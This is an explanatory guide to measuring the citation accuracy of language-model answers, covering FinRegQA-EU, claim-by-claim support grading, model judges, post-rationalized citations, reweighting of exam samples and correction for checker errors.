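In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared citation F1 with the marks that model judges gave the same answers. They collected 2,138 questions that banks and other firms put to two EU regulators, the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority, and the regulators' published answers. They trained Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, to answer such questions.

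The training data was 359 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. To make the worse answers clearly bad, the researchers introduced errors that correspond closely to the five checks. They replaced the cited law with another, replaced the cited article with another from the same law, added a citation of a nonexistent regulation (one supposedly dates from 2039), or added an invented rule with no citation. The paper uses "hallucinated citation" inconsistently. In the worked example it means a regulation that doesn't exist, but in the description of the data it means a superseded or not yet applicable version of a real provision.

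The researchers compared four training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. The other three (DPO, Dr. DPO and GRPO) teach it to prefer the better answer in each pair. The researchers tested every version on 100 new questions. Three model judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and citation quality, and a script calculated citation F1.

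| Version of the model | Judges' overall score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.96 | 0.245 | Not given | About 262 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.07 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.06 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the judges' score the most, from 1.96 to 2.28, but citation F1 fell from 0.245 to 0.181, the lowest of all. The judges' mark for citation quality rose by 0.42, while their mark for accuracy rose by only 0.02. They apparently took a large number of citations as a sign of quality.

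They had little else to go on. Their instructions included the regulator's answer but not the text of the law, so they couldn't look up an article that the regulator hadn't mentioned. They also disagreed about citations. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. For accuracy it was between 0.68 and 0.78, depending on the pair of judges. For citation quality it was 0.41 and 0.35 for two of the pairs and 0.01 for the third. (How far to trust model judges in general is a separate question, and depends partly on whether they can read the source.)

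One test question asked whether Article 97(1)(b) of PSD2, which requires strong customer authentication (a stricter check of the payer's identity), applies when a customer pays by invoice and a credit line covers the payment. The regulator says it does, because the definitions in Article 4 and an annex to the directive bring such payments within its scope. The GRPO version answered "yes" in 24 words and cited only Article 97(1)(b). The version with supervised fine-tuning wrote 415 words with seven citations. It stated that the article applies when a credit line does not cover the funds, suggested asking the regulator, and tentatively concluded that authentication "should be applied". The judges gave the longer answer the higher mark for citation quality.

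### What a mismatch can and cannot prove

Rakhmasari and colleagues describe most of the extra citations as hallucinated. The F1 score can't establish that, because a citation missing from the official answer may be fabricated, real but irrelevant, or a good source that the regulator left out because the answer didn't need to list every relevant provision. The example gives the researchers' view some support, since several citations in the long answer do little for its conclusion, but the paper doesn't report how many of the cited articles don't exist.

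Citing more articles than the official answer does can also lower F1. If the official answer names two articles and the model cites five, F1 can't exceed 4/7, or 0.57, even if the model finds both. If every official answer in the test named two articles, the averages imply that the version with supervised fine-tuning matched roughly 0.64 articles per answer and the GRPO version 0.43. The supervised fine-tuning version, which had the lowest F1, may therefore have found more of the right articles, among many more wrong ones. This calculation is rough because an average of F1 scores is not the F1 score of the averages. Separate precision and recall figures would settle the question, but the results table gives only F1.

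F1 can also be too high, because a script that compares article numbers can't detect a misrepresented citation. In the credit-line example, the long answer cites Article 97(1)(b), so the script counts a match even though the model reversed the rule.

For these reasons, citation F1 is more useful for deciding which citations to read than for judging them. A tester can first use a script to find fabricated citations by comparing each unmatched one with the law's list of articles. The remaining unmatched citations need the wording check, as do matched citations when the exam answer itself is wrong. For the version with supervised fine-tuning, that would mean about 511 citations over the 100 questions. A tester without time for that many can read a random sample of matched and unmatched citations and report the two groups separately.

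## Checking whether the source supports the answer

After finding the cited page or paper, the checker has to decide whether its text establishes the claim. Correct citation details don't show that it does. Bernstein and colleagues found that about half of the references in their orthopaedic test were fully correct. They treat that share as an upper bound on reliability because they didn't check whether the papers supported the advice.

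### Grading one claim at a time

The checker splits the answer into single claims, pairs each claim with the passage cited for it, and grades the pair on the passage alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use four grades for clinical answers:

- Fully supported: the passage establishes every point in the claim.
- Partly supported: the passage establishes some points but not all.
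- Unsupported: the passage establishes none of them.
- Contradicted: the passage conflicts with the claim.

When the grade isn't obvious, it helps to put "according to the citation" in front of the claim and ask whether the sentence is still accurate. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave their model judge this advice in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

Take the 66-year-old woman from the cholesterol question, whose LDL cholesterol is 62 mg/dL on the strongest statin treatment she can tolerate. Asked whether she needs a second drug, a model might reply:

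> Yes. Her heart attack and stroke put her at very high risk. Patients at very high risk should add a drug to the statin if their LDL cholesterol is still 55 mg/dL or above. They have to try ezetimibe before a PCSK9 antibody (*2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*).

The reply is invented, but the guideline is real.

| Claim | What the guideline contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Her history puts her at very high risk | The same classification | Fully supported |
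| Add a drug if LDL cholesterol is 55 or above | The same threshold | Fully supported |
| Ezetimibe has to come first | A choice of ezetimibe, a PCSK9 antibody or both | Contradicted |

The answer "yes" is correct, so marking the exam would not reveal the error in the third claim. That claim was true of the 2018 guideline, so a checker who grades from memory could easily accept it.

How the checker splits the answer into claims affects the grades. If the model had put its last two claims into one sentence, the guideline would support part of the sentence and contradict the rest, and graders could reasonably choose either grade. Splitting too finely inflates the score, because trivial claims such as "statins lower cholesterol" are easy to support.

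The checker also needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. Zhang and colleagues apply a citation only to the nearest claim before it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). Under the first rule, two of the three claims in the reply about the 66-year-old have no citation, and the source contradicts the other. Under the second, the citation covers all three claims, and the source supports two of them.

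### Counting claims and counting answers

Under the second rule, the reply scores 67% if the tester counts claims. If the tester counts whole answers, the reply scores 0 because one claim fails.

The share of claims that are supported can differ from the share of answers that are fully supported. Suppose a model gives ten answers with three claims each, and 10 of the 30 claims are unsupported. The claim score is 67%. If each answer contains one unsupported claim, the answer score is 0%, but if all the unsupported claims are in four answers, it is 60%. The answer score also tends to be lower when answers contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, 73% of three-claim answers will be fully supported, but only 35% of ten-claim answers.

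A checker also has to decide how to count claims that have no citation. Thakur and colleagues give each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They divide the total by the number of citations to get precision, and by the number of sentences to get recall. If three of the reply's claims each had a separate citation, those citations scored 2 points in total, and a fourth claim had none, precision would be 2/3 and recall 2/4. A model that cites only its safest claims can therefore have high precision and low recall.

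### Experts, trained checkers and model judges

Experts are the standard for other graders, but they disagree with one another, and a simple percentage can hide how much. In a test by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, sources supported only 18.4% of the claims, so a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the correct labels 81.6% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

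κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that rejects everything. Seven studies in Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, reported how well human reviewers agreed on whether medical authors had represented their sources correctly, and the average κ was 0.73.

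Entailment models are a cheaper alternative. Developers train them only to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Med-V1, a small language model built by Jin and colleagues, was trained to make much the same decision on 1.5 million synthetic examples. The training raised its accuracy from about 51% to 73%, level with GPT-5 and other large models. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because some of the test's labels were doubtful. Two people reviewed 100 apparent errors from each of the model's two versions and found that 62 and 65 of the verdicts were also acceptable. Another six in each set involved a badly written claim.

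Model judges work from instructions, without such training. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with assessors from NIST, the American standards agency, on answers to web search questions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues compared a judge with five specialists on reports about computer science. Leung and colleagues planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a report on 25 topics, then gave it to eight judges.

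| Grader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of medical quotations (Baethge and Jergas) | Each other | κ 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Three annotators with biomedical training (Jin and colleagues) | Their joint verdict after discussion | 73% to 78% on three grades, 54% to 69% on five |
| Med-V1 (Jin and colleagues) | Human labels | 73% on three grades |
| GPT-5 and other large models (Jin and colleagues) | The same labels | 72% to 74% |
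| GPT-4o (Thakur and colleagues) | NIST assessors | 56% on three grades |
| Judge of research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | Specialists | 69% on full support, 75% on whether a citation supports its claim |
| Eight judges (Leung and colleagues) | Labels reviewed by a person | κ 0.58 to 0.70 on two grades |
| Judge of clinical answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Two annotators | κ 0.81 to 0.86, including between the annotators |

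The rows differ in material and number of grades, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Leung and colleagues' figures probably make the judges look slightly better than they are, because six models proposed the labels before a person reviewed them, and two of those six were also judges.

Judges can be too lenient or too strict. GPT-4o called 18% of citations unsupported, while the human assessors called 35% unsupported. But when an independent person regraded a sample of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. Some assessors had missed a statement in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew.

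The eight judges in Leung and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. They also caught between 86% and nearly all of the planted errors, depending on the type. The wrong rejections may be partly due to the lack of a grade for partial support. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Price didn't predict accuracy among the eight judges, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

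A tester should therefore measure a judge's errors on a sample of the answers in question. Two experts should grade the sample separately, before they see the judge's verdicts. When NIST assessors could see GPT-4o's grade first, their agreement with it rose from 56% to 72%. The two conditions used different questions, but some of the rise is probably deference to the label. The judge also needs the source text, since in the FinRegQA-EU study two judges without it agreed about citation quality no better than chance.

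A judge can still be useful for comparing systems even if many of its verdicts are disputed. GPT-4o ranked the 45 entries in its test much as the assessors did, because errors on single citations partly cancel out over hundreds of citations.

### How often the source supports the claim

SourceCheckup was an early medical benchmark for this check. Wu and colleagues published the journal article in 2025, but the models are from the GPT-4 generation. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the researchers' own account of the preprint, covers five models and 1,200 questions based on a reference work for doctors, Mayo Clinic pages, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 with web search did best, but its sources failed to support 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In one case it recommended 360 joules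 for an older type of defibrillator and cited a source that covered only the newer type.

Unsupported statements seem to have clustered in certain answers. Slightly more than half of the model's answers were fully supported, whereas if each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, only 49% of two-statement answers would be fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones. The scoring was lenient in that it counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it.

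GPT-4 was also the judge. It agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a consensus removes individual mistakes and is easier to match than one physician's verdict.

GPT-5 did little better than its predecessor GPT-4o in Jin and colleagues' test of citation formats. With ordinary written styles, the matched paper failed to support roughly half of either model's claims. GPT-5 made several times as many claims, so its answers contained more supported claims (up to 8.3 on average, against 3.2 for GPT-4o) but also many more unsupported ones. The test counted partial support as support, which favours the models, although Med-V1 didn't have access to the full papers.

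Onweller and colleagues tested later models as "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. They asked general questions that required several sources. For the 11 leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the cited page supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. For three open models, the range was 24% to 51%. The paper calls this percentage "factual accuracy", although a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain it or if the judge is uncertain.

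More searching made the cited pages less likely to support the models' claims. With at most two tool calls (searches or other uses of a tool), the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that a model confuses facts from different pages when combining many of them. A typical exam question needs few searches, so the results for at most two calls may be a better guide to exam answers than the overall range.

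The true rates may be higher than these, because Onweller and colleagues relied on the kind of judge that Leung and colleagues, from the same research group, later found too strict. If a tester knows a judge's error rates, a simple correction is possible:

true share = (measured share − a) / (1 − r − a)

Here r is the share of supporting citations that the judge rejects, and a is the share of failing citations that it accepts. For illustration, if r is 0.30 and a is 0.05, a measured support rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 69%. Leung and colleagues measured their error rates on a single report full of planted errors, so those rates are unsuitable for correcting results on other material.

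Other tests of research agents give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. In finance, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment research couldn't be verified from their citations. For example, one report said the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited dates the closure to 3 November.

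### How often human authors misrepresent a source

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations (attributed statements) in medical publications and estimated an error rate of 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). They estimated that 8.0% of quotations had a major error, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. In a typical minor error, an article refers to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

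The rate has not improved since research on it began in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same researchers, reported a much higher rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from the method. Authors often cite one reference several times, but some studies report only the number of references, so the new review estimates the number of quotations in those studies. The same adjustment lowers the rate in the older studies to 17.0%.

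Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 4% or 5% to 46%, so the human average of 16.9% isn't a precise pass mark for models. GPT-4's 30% in SourceCheckup looks clearly worse than that average. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 23% in the test by Onweller and colleagues is closer, and a strict judge could explain the difference. A fair comparison would need the same questions, graders and rules for people and models. The human error rate also includes citations of a review article instead of the original study, which many tests of models would accept.

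### Did the model use the source?

A citation also implies that the model used the source, but checking whether the source supports the answer can't confirm this. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call a correct citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

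Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and has a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its training data and then found a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened. Post-rationalization becomes visible only when it goes wrong, for instance if the model cites a document that mentions Berlin's nightlife but not that Berlin is the capital.

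They tested for this with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents:

1. They gave the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and it answered with citations.
2. They took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, without any context that would make it evidence.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document among the sources.
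4. If the phrase appeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase doesn't support an answer, so these results suggest that the model often chose its citations by matching words.

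The 57% figure comes from cases where the researchers had planted a phrase to mislead the model, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations a model attaches after forming its answer, or show directly that the answers came from memory, since the model could have read the right document and then cited the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that one model isn't enough to generalize from. Command R+ also wrote each answer without citations before writing a cited version, which may encourage post-rationalization, so systems that work differently could do better.

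### Removing or altering a document

The most direct test is to change the relevant fact in the document. In the cholesterol case, a tester could give the model the guideline passage with the threshold changed from 55 to 65. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 62, so a model that relies on the passage should now answer that she doesn't need a second drug. If it still gives 55 and cites the altered passage, the number came from somewhere else. If it gives 55 but cites another document or none, its citations may well be faithful, because it no longer attributes the number to the passage.

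Removing the passage is a less informative test. If the answer changes, the passage probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the passage, but it may still have used it when it was there, since its memory or another document could supply the same information.

Both tests need several runs with the original document and several with the changed one, because a model's answers vary even when the input is the same. A model might also disregard an altered threshold of 65 that conflicts with its training data, even though it would have relied on the genuine passage.

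This test can't be run on a memory-only answer, because there is no document to remove or edit, and whatever the model learned from the guideline is mixed with what it learned from thousands of other texts. A developer could in principle retrain the model without the guideline, but an exam tester can't. Asking the model where it got the claim doesn't help either, because it generates the reply in the same way as the original citation. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a memory-only citation can't be faithful, since the system retrieved no documents. Systems that write an answer first and search for sources afterwards have the same problem. Their citations may be correct, but they can't show where the answer came from.

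### Does the origin matter if the support is there?

One reply is that a reader who can check whether a source supports a claim doesn't need to know where the claim came from. A doctor who remembers a threshold and then looks up the guideline to cite it has done nothing wrong, and the guideline supports the threshold just as well as if the doctor had read it first. Zhang and colleagues aim to let readers check a claim without opening another document by printing the source's exact words beside it, but the quotes they tested often supported only part of the claim.

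This seems right for a single exam answer that a competent person has checked claim by claim, but it is weaker for answers that nobody checks. A tester who finds 45 of 50 citations correct wants to know what to expect from the next 500, which depends on how the model produced its answers. If the model took its claims from the documents, it should follow the new text when a guideline changes. If it answered from memory and then found a matching page, it may do well until the guideline changes, and then give the old threshold while citing the new edition.

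Post-rationalization can also make an answer look better supported than it is. A model that starts from an answer and then searches for sources that agree with it may cite one supporting trial and leave out three that contradict it. The citation would pass the support check, so the reader would have no reason to look for the other trials.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a model could take a dose from a trial in young adults and recommend it to a 78-year-old. The citation would be correct and faithful, but the checker would still have to notice that the trial included nobody near the patient's age.

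## Scoring the citations of a whole exam

To score a whole exam, a tester has to turn the verdicts on individual citations into a rate. This is easy if someone has checked every citation correctly. But testers usually check only some of the answers or use a tool that makes errors, and either can make the calculated rate far from the true one.

### GPT-5 on an orthopaedic exam

Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5 on the 2024 Orthopaedic In-Training Examination, the yearly test for American trainees in orthopaedic surgery. The exam has 275 questions, and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons sells 203 of them online. On 29 and 30 August 2025, they entered each of those 203 questions in a new chat on the ChatGPT website. They told GPT-5 that it was a resident taking the exam and asked for an answer, brief reasoning and "one relevant reference or guideline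 that supports your answer". They didn't ask for a page or recommendation number, or offer "no source" as an option.

GPT-5 got 159 questions right (78.3%). The pass mark is 67%, and trainees in their fifth year average 73%.

The researchers then checked the citations in all 44 wrong answers and in 44 of the 159 correct ones, chosen at random. One reviewer, who didn't know which answers were correct, searched PubMed, Google Scholar and Google for the first source in each answer, and asked the hospital library for textbooks. The reviewer called a source fabricated if they couldn't find it, and misrepresented if it existed but was on another topic or didn't directly support GPT-5's claim. Singh and Chandrasekhar count both as hallucinations and everything else as accurate.

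This definition treats a source that nobody could find as one that doesn't exist, so some of the "fabricated" citations may only be unverifiable. It also has no class for misdescribed citations, so a real, supportive paper cited with the wrong year presumably counted as accurate. The paper doesn't give separate numbers for fabricated and misrepresented citations.

The reviewer found hallucinated citations in 22 of the 44 wrong answers (50%) and 7 of the 44 correct ones (15.9%). GPT-5's explanation fully matched the official one for 42 of the 44 correct answers, so at least five of the seven with hallucinated citations still had sound reasoning.

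### From the sample to the whole exam

Together, the two groups have 29 hallucinated citations in 88 answers, or 33%. According to the abstract, one in three answers cited fabricated or misrepresented evidence. That rate is correct for the 88 answers but too high for the whole exam, because wrong answers make up half of the sample but only 22% of the exam, and they had hallucinated citations three times as often as correct answers.

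Checking every wrong answer is a sensible way to compare wrong answers with correct ones. To get a rate for the exam, though, each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

rate = (44 × 22/44 + 159 × 7/44) / 203 = (22 + 25.3) / 203 = 23.3%

Each correct answer in the sample represents about 3.6 correct answers in the exam, while each wrong answer represents only itself. The estimate is still rough. The 95% confidence interval for 7 of 44 is about 8% to 29%, so the rate for this run of the exam is probably between 17% and 34%.

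The same problem affects another result in the paper. Singh and Chandrasekhar report that GPT-5 got 44.7% of image questions and 54% of text questions right. Both figures are far below its overall score of 78.3%, which would be impossible if they covered the whole exam and every question was one type or the other. They come from the same sample, in which half the answers were wrong. Reweighting them to match the overall score gives about 75% and 81%.

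### Does a hallucinated citation signal a wrong answer?

The reweighted numbers also show how far a reader can use the citation to judge the answer. These are the estimates for all 203 questions:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated citation | 22 | 25 | 47 | 47% |
| Accurate citation | 22 | 134 | 156 | 14% |
| All answers | 44 | 159 | 203 | 22% |

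A hallucinated citation roughly doubles the chance that the answer is wrong, from 22% to 47%. Without the reweighting, the chance would seem to be 76% (22 of 29). Because the sample of correct answers is small, the 47% could be anywhere from about 32% to 64%.

Hallucinated citations are a reasonable guide to which answers to check first. A reviewer with time for only 47 of the 203 answers would find about 22 errors by choosing those with hallucinated citations, compared with about 10 by choosing at random. But an accurate citation doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer. Half of the wrong answers had accurate citations, and about one in seven answers with an accurate citation was wrong.

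Checking citations only where the model lost marks doesn't work well either. More than half of GPT-5's hallucinated orthopaedic citations probably accompanied correct answers, as most of the wrong citations did in the first round of the Portuguese accountants' exam. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) tested four models and looked for false or unsupported medical statements (not citations as such) only in responses that scored less than 100%. They found such statements in 11% to 20% of questions. The same approach would have found 22 of GPT-5's estimated 47 hallucinated orthopaedic citations, for a rate of 11% instead of 23%.

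The 47% also can't be applied to a more accurate model. By Bayes' rule, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a newer model gets 95% of the questions right but has the same hallucination rates, 50% for wrong answers and 15.9% for correct ones. An answer with a hallucinated citation would then have a 14% chance of being wrong, and one with an accurate citation would have a 3% chance.

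*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in a system with retrieval, an assistant built to answer dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Three physicians rated the cited passages for each of 192 questions. The assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. That works out to 11 errors in 154 supported answers and 13 in 38 unsupported ones, so nearly half of the errors had a citation that most of the physicians thought supported the answer.

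The link between wrong answers and misrepresented citations is probably partly built into the definition. A reliable source is unlikely to support a false claim, so a false claim tends to count as both a wrong answer and a misrepresented citation. Chanda and colleagues go further and argue that no source can truly support an incorrect answer, so the 11 citations only appeared to.

The 22 accurate citations behind GPT-5's wrong answers don't necessarily contradict this, because the reviewer checked each source against GPT-5's stated claim, not the answer letter it chose. A model can cite a real trial for a true statement about early surgery and still pick the wrong time limit. Counting fabricated references separately would help. If they were more common behind wrong answers, the link couldn't just be the same false claim counted twice.

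### Are guidelines worse than textbooks?

Singh and Chandrasekhar also rank types of source by reliability, with guidelines last and textbooks among the most reliable. They suggest that frequent updates to guidelines may lead to outdated citations. That explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to support the ranking. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the paper's counts with the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

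| Type of source | Hallucinated | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 5 of 12 | 41.7% | 19% to 68% |
| Randomized trials | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 7% to 59% |
| Cohort studies | 4 of 17 | 23.5% | 10% to 47% |
| Reviews | 6 of 26 | 23.1% | 11% to 42% |
| Textbooks | 2 of 20 | 10.0% | 3% to 30% |
| Websites and other | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |

All the intervals overlap, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so the difference is worth testing directly. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for guidelines against textbooks. Even that overstates the evidence, because the two types were chosen for their contrasting rates after the results were known.

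The hallucinated citations in the table add up to 19, but the paper's total is 29. The citation counts do add up to 88, so the breakdown is missing ten hallucinated ones. If all ten cited textbooks, the textbook rate would be 12 of 20, the highest in the table.

The rates by citation type also come from the sample in which half the answers were wrong. Reweighting them would require knowing how many guideline citations came from wrong answers, which the paper doesn't report. For now, a tester has no good reason to check textbooks less carefully than guidelines.

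### One reviewer, one run

Whether a paper "directly supports" a claim is partly a matter of judgement, so it takes at least two reviewers to measure how often they disagree. Seifi and Seyfi report that the two specialists in their neurocritical care test agreed on 286 of 300 references, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. The specialists were mostly comparing references with real papers, so agreement on whether a paper supports a claim would probably be lower.

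Singh and Chandrasekhar acknowledge that a single run is only a snapshot. More runs would show how much the citations vary, but they wouldn't add new questions. A bootstrap can account for this by repeatedly drawing questions at random, with replacement and with all their runs attached, and recalculating the rate each time. Thousands of repeats show how much the rate varies. Topaz and colleagues did this with the 69 passages in their 26-model study, and the interval for their fabrication rate of 55.4% was 50.2% to 60.5%. If they had treated the 24,518 responses as independent, the interval would have been only about 0.6 points either side.

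The orthopaedic paper also doesn't state whether GPT-5 could search the web. The 23% could therefore reflect references recalled from memory, misreadings of pages it had opened, or both. Bernstein and colleagues state that search was available in their orthopaedic test, but they didn't record when ChatGPT used it. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the GPT-5 study is more useful as an example of how to score an exam than as evidence about current systems.

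### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a model gives 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fabricated. A tool catches 95% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones:

| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 810 | 815 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A tester who reports the share of citations that the tool flags will publish a fabrication rate of 18.5%, although the true rate is 10%. The tool is fairly accurate on both real and fabricated citations, but there are nine times as many real ones, so it wrongly flags almost as many real citations as it correctly flags fabricated ones.

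Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let t be the true fabrication rate, c the share of fabricated citations that the tool catches, and f the share of real ones that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

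and solving for t gives

t = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, t = (0.185 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. The same formula, applied to accepted citations instead of flagged ones, corrects for a judge's errors on support.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that, without correction, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This tool overstates the fabrication rate when fewer than two thirds of the citations are fabricated, and understates it when more are. The overstatement is largest for models that fabricate the fewest citations. If a model fabricates 1% of its citations, the tool flags about 11%.

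The correction recovers the rate, but it doesn't identify which 90 of the 185 flagged citations are real. A tester who wants to name the fabricated ones still has to look up each flagged citation.

### Where the error rates come from

To find c and f, a person has to check a sample of fabricated and real citations and compare the verdicts with the tool's. The sample adds its own uncertainty. If the tester measured the two rates on 100 fabricated and 100 real citations, the corrected rate of 10% would have a 95% interval of about 3% to 17%, and more than four fifths of the variance would come from the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 real citations instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 13%. So when fabrication is rare, it makes sense to spend most of the checking time on real citations. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten of each kind, and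 using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise a corrected figure can be when this sample is small. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anything from zero to almost 10%. The standard error is so large mainly because the estimate of false alarms came from only 32 people without HIV.

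The formula can also give impossible results. If the tool in the fabrication example flagged only 8% of a model's citations, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means the error rates don't fit the material. The correction fails when c and f are equal, because the tool then flags real and fabricated citations equally often. HalRef, which did no better than chance in Badalova and Mayr's test, comes close to this, so no formula can get a usable rate from its results.

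A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well model judges separated right from wrong answers to exam-style questions, using c − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on one small model's answers and 0.18 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better model look worse than the other, with apparent confidence.

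The same could easily happen with citations. Suppose two models both fabricate 10% of their citations, but the second often shortens titles, so the tool wrongly flags 20% of its real references, compared with 10% of the first model's. The tool then flags 27.5% of the second model's citations. Correcting that figure with the tool's error rates for the first model gives 20.6%, so the second model seems to fabricate about twice as many citations as the first. To avoid this, a tester has to hand-check a sample from each model.

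A tester who uses a tool to check a sample like the orthopaedic one needs to both reweight the results and correct for the tool's errors. The order doesn't matter if the tool's error rates are the same for wrong and correct answers, but if they differ, the tester should correct each group separately before reweighting.

### What to report

Many studies leave out details that readers need to judge the score. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to 2024. Only 27.6% reported the exact model version, 41.1% the full prompts and 22.8% how many times the researchers asked each question.

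Two checklists cover these basics. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, list what to report about the model, the prompt and repeated runs, including how consistent the runs were. REFINE, a checklist for medical AI studies, also asks for the number and experience of the human raters, their agreement, and intervals for the results. Besides the record of each run, a report on an exam's citations should include:

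- The definition of a hallucinated citation, and whether the rate is a share of citations, answers or questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, for example, counts a real paper as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year are wrong, so a paper with only a wrong year passes.
- Separate counts of fabricated, misdescribed, misrepresented and unverifiable citations.
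- The number of refusals and of answers without a source, and whether the rate includes them. Leaving out refusals doubled the fabrication rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in the study by Topaz and colleagues.
- The same counts for correct and wrong answers separately, so that readers can reweight them.
- How the tester chose the answers to check, and the rate for the whole exam if the sample isn't representative.
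- The number of raters, their expertise, whether they knew which answers were correct, and their agreement before they discussed any cases, both as a percentage and as kappa.
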